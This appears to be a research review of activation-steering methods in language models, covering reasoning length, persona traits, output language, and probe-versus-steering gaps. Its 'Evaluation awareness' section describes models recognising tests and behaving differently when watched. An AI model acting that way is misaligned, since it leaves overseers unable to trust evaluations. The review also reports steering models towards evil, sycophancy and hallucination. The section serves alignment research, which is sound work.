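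Li and colleagues compared FlowSteer with SEAL, which adds a difference in means. Both methods used the same training problems and steered the same layer at the blank lines between reasoning steps. The table gives averages over four sets of mathematics problems and one of programming tasks.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No steering | 44.2% | 6,936 | 2,263 |
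| | SEAL | 56.5% | 5,341 | 2,633 |
| | FlowSteer | 58.0% | 5,083 | 2,285 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No steering | 68.5% | 5,327 | 3,221 |
| | SEAL | 73.1% | 4,605 | 2,847 |
| | FlowSteer | 74.5% | 4,181 | 2,563 |
| QwQ-32B | No steering | 81.4% | 5,446 | 4,429 |
| | SEAL | 82.4% | 5,072 | 4,154 |
| | FlowSteer | 87.1% | 4,922 | 4,215 |

Shorter reasoning came with higher accuracy here, whereas Cheng and colleagues saw a small loss. The token limits may explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues stopped most answers at 10,000 tokens and those on AIME 2024 at 15,000, while Cheng and colleagues allowed 32,768. Without steering, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 13,807 tokens on average on AIME 2024, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit before finishing. The last column fits this explanation. That model's correct answers were no shorter with FlowSteer, so the saving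 must have come from attempts that would otherwise have failed.

FlowSteer's lead over SEAL is less certain. Li and colleagues ran each test once and reported each method's result at its best steering strength. On QwQ-32B, most of the 5.7-point gain over no steering came from eight more correct answers across two contests with 30 and 40 problems.

### Character and writing style

In 2025 Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors, which are built from a plain description of a character trait. A language model uses the description to write instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and questions to ask under both. The model under study answers the questions, and the vector is the difference between its mean hidden representations for answers with and without the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two uses besides adding a trait: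 subtracting the vector to suppress unwanted traits that fine-tuning introduced, and monitoring how strongly a trait is present.

*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reused the original questions on newer models. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. The table shows the highest trait score reached with average coherence of at least 75. The first figure in each cell is for a plain difference in means. The second is for a version of FLAS, the network that moves states in several small steps, that was trained on answers showing the traits.

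| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 4.7 → 43.0 | 3.3 → 71.5 | 21.2 → 68.9 |
| Sycophantic (flattering) | 63.6 → 90.5 | 89.9 → 87.2 | 86.1 → 94.4 |
| Hallucinating (inventing facts) | 57.3 → 91.9 | 98.7 → 88.1 | 97.2 → 94.8 |

The plain vector made Qwen and Gemma flatter users or invent facts, and the trained network often did no better. For "evil", the plain vector reached only low scores before the text became incoherent.

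Results on a few dramatic traits are weak evidence about how well steering handles ordinary style requests. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, applied the persona-vector method to 36 writing preferences, such as using emoji, sounding formal or writing in rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tuned the layer and strength for each preference on short questions like "What makes a good cup of coffee?". Even on these questions, some vectors barely changed the style or made the text incoherent.

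They then used the same vectors for 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many styles weakened, more of them in summaries than in emails. The vectors for headings and for addressing the reader as "you" transferred badly in both models, but the vector for tweet style worked better than before. A different judge model scored the summaries and emails on a different scale, which may account for some of the change.

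Users usually want several preferences at once, so Subbiah and colleagues also combined the vectors. They tried adding them at different layers, adding them at one layer after removing any overlap, and averaging them. In one variant they first scaled each vector to length 1:

h′ = h + α · (1/n) Σ v_j / ‖v_j‖

Here n is the number of vectors. With two vectors, on the original short questions, the methods gave these average scores out of 100:

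| Method | Qwen, trait | Qwen, coherence | Llama, trait | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average, each at its own strength | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method scored at least 15 points lower than a single vector, which had scored about 76 for its trait on Qwen and 72 on Llama. In the tests on summaries and emails, which combined up to four vectors, trait scores kept falling as vectors were added. With four, most methods produced text that expressed the preferences weakly or not at all. Coherence also fell, except with unit vectors.

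With this formula, unit vectors kept the text coherent largely because the model receives less steering as traits are added. If the n vectors are perpendicular to one another, each trait gets a push of α/n and the total push has length α/√n. Going from one vector to four therefore halves the total push and cuts the push for each trait to a quarter. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising α with each added trait, which means tuning it again for every combination.

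### Output language

Multilingual models sometimes answer in the wrong language, most often when the question is in one language and the user wants the answer in another. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, steer against this error with vectors from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. For each language they average the hidden states over its sentences. Because the sentences are translations of one another, the average over all languages represents their shared content, and subtracting it leaves a vector r for the language itself. When question and answer should be in different languages, they push away from one and towards the other:

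h′ = h + α (r_target − r_source) / ‖r_target − r_source‖

The steering is applied at every layer. On Qwen 2.5, skipping one of the first or last layers did the most damage. Steering methods usually favour the middle layers, which may matter less here because they do much of their work in a form close to English, whatever the language of the text.

The table covers questions in languages such as German and Persian, with instructions to answer in a different language. The first results column gives the share of lines in the requested language. The second gives the share of answers that were both correct and in that language. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary questions, where the answer should be in the language of the question.

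| Model | Lines in the requested language | Correct, in the requested language | Correct, same language as the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1% → 93.7% | 16.6% → 25.4% | 64.4% → 61.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.0% → 88.1% | 27.8% → 32.1% | 61.8% → 62.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% → 76.1% | 17.9% → 27.4% | 38.5% → 38.3% |

With steering, Llama's scores on translations of the general-knowledge test MMLU stayed within 0.4 points of its original scores. An earlier method called LSI, which changes only the coordinates most specific to each language, lost between 4 and 12 points on the same questions. Llama's result is weak evidence about how steering affects writing, because the model only had to give the letter of the right option.

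When the answer had to be in another language, steering raised the share of text in the right language much more than the share of correct answers. Llama's share of correct answers was about half its share of lines in the requested language before steering, and about a quarter afterwards. This comparison is rough because one figure counts lines and the other counts answers, but it suggests that many of the answers that steering moved into the right language were wrong. For answers in Swahili, Llama's share of lines in the right language rose from 38.6% to 72.4%, while its share of correct answers fell from 22.2% to 13.1%. Sterz and colleagues also added a small network to ReCoVeR and trained it on 4,400 examples. This version raised Llama's average share of correct answers to 40.6%.

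### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A test reveals little about a model that behaves differently whenever it notices the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

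In each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, hidden states at the best layer separated test questions from real users' requests with an AUROC above 0.7. This is better than chance but far from reliable, and at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5. The two kinds of prompt were already partly separable in the base versions of Olmo, and fine-tuning on example answers made the separation clearer.

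At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The hidden states were also poor predictors of which answers would contain one. Their correlation with the judge's scores for the answers stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better.

Steering still changed what the models wrote. Heidari and colleagues tested it on four models, with a judge model scoring each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour to the test). Steering towards awareness raised the average score by about 1.5 points on Qwen3-8B, 0.7 on Olmo3-7B and 0.2 on Olmo3-32B. On Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many settings produced empty answers. Steering in the opposite direction did not reliably lower the scores, which were already close to zero. Because the judge read only the text, these results show that steering can make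 a model write about tests more often, but not that it makes the model behave as it would outside a test. Heidari and colleagues do cite earlier work by Hua and others that reported such a shift.

### Gradual and sudden responses

Character traits come closest to being steered to a chosen level. Jin, Wang and colleagues measured the average trait score at several steering strengths and fitted a curve that never falls, so a user can choose a score and read off the strength. On new questions, requests for sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 from Qwen3-8B gave 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Over seven traits, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model. But 6 to 14 of the 28 requests per model lay outside the curve's range, and all these figures come from the trained network, not from plain vectors.

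Steering changes reasoning length gradually only when it pushes towards longer answers. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, built a vector from wordy and terse examples and tested it at different strengths (α) on four models. As α rose from 0 to 40, Qwen2.5-7B's median answer grew from 203 to 258 tokens. At higher strengths, answers ran on to the limit of 2,048 tokens. Pushing towards brevity shortened the answers a little, and then the models suddenly produced nothing.

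| Model | Average length of the hidden state | Strengths with few failures | Greatest shortening before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | −40 to 40 | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | −200 to 200 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 27% |

Each median comes from only about ten prompts, but the collapse appeared in all four models. FlowSteer's savings of 10 to 27% are in the same range. Stolfo and colleagues' conciseness vector shortened one of Phi-3's answers far more without a collapse, so the floor may apply only to prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, as Bhandari and Wade's did.

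Steering a model's choice of software tool has a sharp threshold. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering towards a particular tool passed 50% accuracy at a strength between 0.50 and 0.61 in all eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters. This is likely because calling a tool is a single decision, which changes once the steering outweighs the model's preference for another tool. Prompts for which the model has similar preferences would then switch at similar strengths. A trait score averages over many sentences and answers, which hides individual jumps.

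Traits within one model can also respond differently to increasing steering strength. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that autonomy and deference grew smoothly with strength until the output abruptly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at medium strengths and then settled into a different behaviour at high ones. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration made the model ask the user fewer questions but did not lead it to do anything else instead. Neither the length of the vector nor the accuracy of the probe behind it predicted which pattern a trait followed.

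### Broad traits and exact requirements

Among the 36 writing preferences, the vectors that worked best in both models included those for bullet points, step-by-step structure, and formal and informal tone. The worst included those for rhyme, screenplay format and if-then sentences. Subbiah and colleagues explain that the successful styles affect the whole text and resemble what models often write anyway, while rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. Similarly, lowercase applies to the whole text, while a required closing sentence affects only the end.

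A style that affects more of the text isn't always easier to steer. Capitals for emphasis affect only a few words, yet they were among the ten styles that steering controlled best in both models, while writing in the third person affects nearly every sentence and was among the ten worst. Output language is an exact requirement that a program can check, and steering controls it well, probably because every word of the answer reflects it.

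Training also determines what a vector can bring out. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were already strong without steering, so a vector could add little. The largest gains were in traits that the models' default behaviour excludes, such as exaggeration and sycophancy. Of 19 general character traits, 16 responded to steering in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the "evil" answers that the method needs as examples, Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a fine-tuned version of it. That vector brought out the trait in the original model, and the remaining refusals appeared in its chain of thought.

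## If a probe can read a property, can the same direction control it?

Many steering methods are based on the assumption that a direction which predicts a behaviour will also produce it when added to the hidden state. ITI chooses attention heads by how well they separate true from false answers, and Heo and colleagues steered with the weights of their compliance probe.

A direction that lets a probe read a property may fail to control it for several reasons. The model may encode the property without using it. Later layers may barely respond to movement along the direction. The direction may also overlap with others that the model needs for the task, so that pushing along it damages the answer.

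### An invented country

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matching questions about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the invented questions. Adding the difference in mean activations (invented minus real) made the model refuse less often. Galeone and colleagues think this vector mostly captured how the two sets of questions were worded.

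They built a second detection direction by subtracting the unembedding matrix's columns for confident opening words such as "The" from its columns for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". This direction also separated the two sets, but it contributed little to the prediction of the next word. Near the output, the model gave "Nor", the first piece of the country's name, a probability of about 99%. The component along the detection direction was typically one-twelfth the size of the rest of the hidden state, and removing it left the prediction essentially unchanged.

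Galeone and colleagues report a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20 between this direction and a similar one for refusal in four models, and treat the stable value as a sign of the gap between detection and control. A simpler explanation is that the two directions are built from overlapping word lists. Both add the column for "I" and subtract the one for "The", while one adds the column for "It" and the other subtracts it. If all the columns were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

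Formatting was easier to control. The same model always wrapped its JSON answers in the marks that open and close a block of code. The difference between the unembedding columns for an opening brace and for those marks gave a direction that distinguished the two formats, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the marks from every answer. Yet a difference-in-means direction for the same behaviour was almost perpendicular to it. Galeone and colleagues conclude that researchers can't use the angle between two directions to predict whether a behaviour is steerable.

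### The best probe and the best steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between a classifier and the difference in means:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is again the covariance, I is the identity matrix, and ∝ means "proportional to". Setting λ = 0 gives the weights of a probe, and a very large λ gives the plain difference in means. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the direction is (0.71, −0.71) at λ = 0 and (0.89, −0.45) at λ = 1, and it approaches (1, 0) as λ grows.

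A direction could look better at steering just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average change in next-word probabilities on neutral sentences. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B.

| | Best probe in the range | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
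| AUROC for reading the property | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Steering effect for truthfulness | 21 to 64% | 100% |
| Steering effect for sentiment | 99 to 111% | 100% |

In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for reading was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better than the difference in means. That advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma, and shrank in Qwen, when the texts used for reading matched those used for steering.

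Steering directions also carried over between models less well than probes did. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The translated probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance, while the translated steering directions, computed as differences in means, kept 44 to 93% of their steering effect. Part of that loss may come from the map.

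### Vectors that suppress what they detect

Torop and colleagues found a more misleading failure, which they call inverted steering vectors. These vectors separate examples with a property from examples without it well, but adding them produces the opposite of that property. They studied five properties in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B: accepting correction, seeking wealth, preferring short-term rewards, refusing requests and being truthful.

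For each attention head, they computed the difference between its mean activations on outputs with and without the property. They kept the heads whose difference vector separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.85, or 0.80 for truthfulness. They then steered one head at a time on multiple-choice questions, at more than 40 strengths between −200 and 200. They discarded any strength that produced more invalid answers than the unsteered model gave, or that made the model choose the same option more than 80% of the time. This removes the most obvious cases where steering just forces a particular answer label.

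A vector detected wealth-seeking in Qwen with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the answers less wealth-seeking. For each of the 15 combinations of model and property, the researchers used one set of questions to select the three strongest of these inverted vectors and the three strongest ordinary ones, then measured them again on another set. Because they searched for the strongest cases, the result shows that inverted vectors occur in all three models but not how common they are.

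Earlier studies had found individual prompts on which a vector backfires. An inverted vector instead has the wrong effect on average over all prompts, so a researcher can correct it by reversing its sign. Finding out which vectors to reverse is harder. Generating Gemma's answers to one set of questions took nearly three minutes for one attention head at one steering strength, and a judge model then had to score them.

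Their shortcut needs no generated text. Adding a head's own vector always increases that head's projection on the vector, so the head itself can't reveal the sign. Later heads can. While the model reads a question, the researcher steers head A and measures how far the output of a later head B moves along B's own vector for the property:

shift = (output of B with steering − output of B without steering) · v_B

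They average this shift over many questions and divide it by the standard deviation of B's normal projections, which puts all heads on one scale:

κ(α) = average shift / standard deviation

Suppose that adding head A's vector at strengths α of −1, 1 and 2 shifts head B's projection by 0.4, −0.4 and −0.8, and that this projection normally has a standard deviation of 2. Dividing each shift by 2 gives κ values of 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, so the slope of κ against α is −0.2. The negative slope means that adding A's vector changes head B as if the property were absent. Torop and colleagues average these slopes over all later heads that separate the property well and call the result the spoof score.

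The spoof score separated inverted vectors from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.91, and its sign alone correctly classified 81% of the 90 vectors. The AUROC was 0.99 for the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects, so accuracy on typical, weaker heads may be below 81%. The measurement took about three seconds per strength for Gemma.

ITI gives all the heads it steers the same sign. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign for heads with negative spoof scores and compared the two methods on freely written answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. In 30 experiments, they tried to strengthen or weaken each of the five properties in each of three models. Reversing the sign improved the result in 27 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

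The table shows the average truthfulness score for Gemma, from 0 to 1. Without steering it was 0.71.

| Aim | Ordinary ITI | ITI with reversed signs |
|---|---|---|
| More truthful | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Less truthful | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Ordinary ITI had no effect in one direction and the wrong effect in the other. Torop and colleagues suggest that wrong signs may explain why ITI's results have varied so much between studies. They don't explain why a head's vector becomes inverted, and they treat the response of later heads as a symptom rather than the cause.

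### A readable mistake that steering didn't correct

Reversing a sign helps only if the direction controls the behaviour. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) looked for a direction that would correct mistakes in medical reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times each. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of the ten attempts. More than 99% of all wrong answers were that long, so the label effectively marks wrong answers to questions that the model usually gets right.

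A probe distinguished these slips from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%, and the probe caught only 34% of the slips, so this signal is reliable but weak. A separate probe distinguished slips from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tried 29 configurations to correct the mistakes on 1,273 new questions, but none reliably raised accuracy. The configurations included differences in means, probe weights, interventions on several layers at once, vectors from the end of the prompt, and subspaces of up to five dimensions.

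| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Vector chosen by type of mistake | −0.2 |
| The same, at five layers | −1.6 |
| Vectors from the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Direction common to all types of mistake | −12.1 |
| Removing the "overthinking" direction | −3.6 |
| Removing a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| Small trained non-linear network | +2.8 |

The steering was strong enough to change 38 to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined in detail. For two kinds of vector, at least twice as many answers became wrong as became right. The same software also steered refusals successfully.

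Liu's explanation is entanglement. About 88% of the "overthinking" direction lies along a direction common to all types of mistake. Removing the "overthinking" direction hurt accuracy while removing random directions did not, so the model may need that direction to reason correctly. A simpler obstacle, also present in logic problems, is that the right option changes from question to question.

The evidence that the effect is zero is weaker than Liu suggests. Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 points. Liu calculates that 29 results near zero would be almost impossible if every configuration had such a gain, but the configurations share the same questions, so their results are not independent.

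A correctness probe was still useful without steering. Discarding the 40% of answers it scored lowest raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised overall accuracy by 7.4 points, but required ten times the compute.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar limit on trivia questions. They steered their three models towards "unknown" with a vector based on the difference between questions the model could and could not answer in six attempts. When the model's wrong answer varied between attempts, steering turned an extra 18 to 44% of these errors into "I don't know". When the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, steering turned only an extra 2 to 5% into "I don't know". Steering rarely produced the right answer, even where other attempts had found it, and a random direction corrected about as many errors.

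### Which features in a probe affect the answer

A probe's weights may mix parts that matter to the model with parts that only help the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated them with a sparse autoencoder. Their probe told true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B while the prompt instructed the model to lie. They scored each SAE feature by how well its decoder direction d_i aligns with the probe's weights w:

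c_i = w · d_i

They also ranked the features by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Then they removed 16 features at a time from the hidden state and counted how often the answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Strongest by sensitivity alone | 5.4% |
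| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so this probe had found something the model uses. Alignment with the probe alone poorly predicted which features carried the effect, because it ignores how active a feature is. Features high in both rankings changed more answers than features ranked high only by the probe, but the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Nearly all the changes went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the features controlled which answer the model gave rather than its honesty. The experiment covers one model and one layer.

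Choosing features that people can understand doesn't solve the problem either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured interpretability by having a judge model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering quality with a single score that combined how well the output expressed the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was.

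The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the most interpretable features within one dictionary steer best. Xie's lowercase features, whose labels had nothing to do with letter case, suggest that the most interpretable features don't necessarily steer best.

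Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the model's output. They amplified one feature and measured the change in confidence over the k most probable next tokens, where confidence is:

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p(token j)

A low C_k means these tokens have high probabilities. Features that changed C_k most, in either direction, steered 52.5% better on average than those chosen by the best earlier method. Among the selected features, interpretability was no longer linked to steering. Some of the 52.5% gain may come from selection, because the researchers kept the group of features that steered best for each SAE.

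### Training a probe where the model responds

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, used the same idea to repair probes. For a small push along v, they approximate the change in the total probability of the words that express a concept as a product:

change ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J describes how each logit responds to a small change in the hidden state, so Jv lists the changes in the logits. The list r has a 1 for every word that expresses the concept and a 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

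The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the push affects the output. The second, responsiveness, is small when the concept's words are nearly impossible or already nearly certain in this context. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's words over others, and can be negative.

In the earlier lowercase example, "The" had a probability of 90%, "the" 9% and "lower" 1%, and the vector changed their logits by 0, 2 and 3. If we count "the" and "lower" as the concept's words, capacity is 0.64, responsiveness is 0.30 and alignment is 0.99. Their product is 0.19, so a push of 0.1 would raise the chance of a lowercase word by about 2 percentage points. If "The" had a probability of 99.9%, responsiveness would fall to 0.03.

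Across 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a vector suppress the concept it represents. Most of the models' sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand.

An ordinary probe can use any direction that helps it classify, including directions that barely affect later layers. Shafran and Geva therefore restricted the weights of their probe, which they call a causal probe, during training. They averaged the model's sensitivity over many examples and the next few words, kept the 128 directions it was most sensitive to, and projected the probe's weights back onto them after each training step.

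Causal probes steered better than ordinary probes on a combined score for the concept and fluency, by a median of 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama. Their detection accuracy was only slightly lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%. This is strong evidence that ordinary probes fail partly because they rely on directions that the rest of the network doesn't use. Causal probes are a smaller advance as a steering method, because they often only matched the difference in means, which takes no training.

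### Readable from the first checkpoint

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when during training a readable direction can first be used to control the model. Xun used six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000. At each point, Xun trained a probe to read the answer to simple tasks from the hidden states, then steered the model with the probe's weights.

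The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first saved point in every model. The models' own answers took much longer to improve. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and saved point. It was harmful in four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps. It helped in one, but that effect had disappeared by the next saved point. Chance would produce about two detectable effects in 48 combinations.

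Xun calls this pattern lagged coupling, meaning that information becomes readable before it becomes causal. The information clearly becomes readable, but steering never became reliably effective in these models, so the experiment can't show that control comes later. The probe may also be detecting a surface difference between the prompts, since it is almost perfect while the model's answers are still at chance.

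Xun explains the gap by saying that the models store the information more and more strongly but use it less and less in their output. The hidden state's component along the probe direction grew by up to 57 times, while the steering effect divided by the size of that component stayed below 0.11%. Two OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern more weakly. But this ratio is not a true percentage, because it divides a change in logits by a length. It also falls whenever the component grows and the effect stays the same.

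### What a null result rules out

A null result applies only to the vector, layer, tokens and strengths that the researchers tried. Xun steered with probe weights to test whether the reading direction itself gives control, but Sadeghi and Becker found that such directions often steer worse than the difference in means. Xun's flat curves therefore don't rule out that another vector could steer a Pythia model. Liu likewise presents the medical result as a limit on fixed linear steering, not as proof that correction is impossible, and the small trained network did raise accuracy. Torop and colleagues' results for Gemma's truthfulness show that heads with opposite effects can produce an apparent null.

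Researchers also need to show that their vector changes the model's behaviour. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a pattern from behavioural economics in which people tend to take more risk after losing money on paper, and less once the loss is settled. In Gemma 3 4B, a difference-in-means vector from 756 pairs of prompts distinguished paper outcomes from settled ones, including in new prompts. Walsh and Barkett then steered the model with this vector as it chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "settled" or "paper", and the median did not change.

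This doesn't show that the model's representation of a settled loss has no influence on its bets. In a separate check, Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to label each situation as paper or settled and steered it with a closely related vector. Strong steering raised the share of "settled" labels only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Since the vector barely changed how Gemma labeled the property it was derived from, it could hardly test whether that property affects Gemma's bets. The language models they tested without steering didn't follow the human pattern either, so there may have been no effect to strengthen.

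A poor reading result doesn't rule out control either. In Gemma 2 2B, the refusal direction of Galeone and colleagues separated invented things from real ones with an AUROC of only about 0.7. They rotated their detection direction 15 degrees towards it and used the result for steering. The model then refused 60% of questions about plausible but invented things, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora", up from 13% without steering. It wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. They compared the rotated direction only with no steering on these questions, so it is unclear how much the rotation itself contributed. In a preliminary test with 20 questions about invented things, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave 80 to 90% refusals, compared with 60% without steering.

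## Why does one vector work on some prompts and fail on others?

Some vectors have the opposite of the intended effect on average, and a researcher can correct those by reversing the sign. Other vectors have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many individual prompts. Reversing the sign of these vectors doesn't help, because it causes the wrong effect on the prompts where they had worked.

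### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering separately for each prompt. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality, opinions and attitude to risk. One set tests for a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later.

They ran the model on each question with either answer filled in, and took the difference in mean hidden states at the answer token. They added this vector at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour:

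m = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

Tan and colleagues repeated this at seven strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to m. If the vector works, m rises with α. They call a prompt anti-steerable if m falls instead. Every behaviour had some anti-steerable prompts, and for several behaviours almost half the prompts were anti-steerable.

The form of the answers was part of the cause. Some vectors worked much better when the answer showing the behaviour was "B" than when it was "A", and others did the reverse. "Yes" and "No" had similar effects. This explained much of the variation between prompts in some datasets and very little in others. Balancing the examples doesn't remove the problem, because Tan and colleagues had already shuffled the answers so that each letter stood for the behaviour equally often. Correcting for the model's general preference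 for one letter doesn't remove it either, because that changes the starting value of m but not how much steering changes m.

Mostly the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in both models. Tan and colleagues also added text to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added text. This is inconvenient because people mostly steer to get behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

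### What the training examples reveal

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) asked whether one can predict a vector's reliability from the hidden states used to build it. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (June 2025), is a longer version of the work. Both cover Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of the same question sets. The researchers built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

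They tried two geometric measures. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the vector and the individual differences h(x₊) − h(x₋) that it averages. Separability measures how far apart the two groups of states lie along the vector, compared with their spread:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

If the two means are 2 apart and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 2. If the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4.

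Across the 36 datasets, both measures correlated significantly with the average effect of steering and with the share of anti-steerable questions. In the six most steerable datasets, 9.5 to 22.5% of test questions were anti-steerable, depending on how the researchers built the vector. In the six least steerable datasets, around half were.

The longer study also compares the typical length of an individual difference with the length of the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the average shorter. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences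 in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines between the differences and the steering vector of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

Because of this cancellation, the link between agreement and the *size* of the effect is weaker evidence. The researchers added every vector at α = 1 without scaling it to a fixed length, so datasets with poor agreement also received a smaller push. The link with the *share* of anti-steerable questions is better evidence, since a small push in the right direction should still move m the right way.

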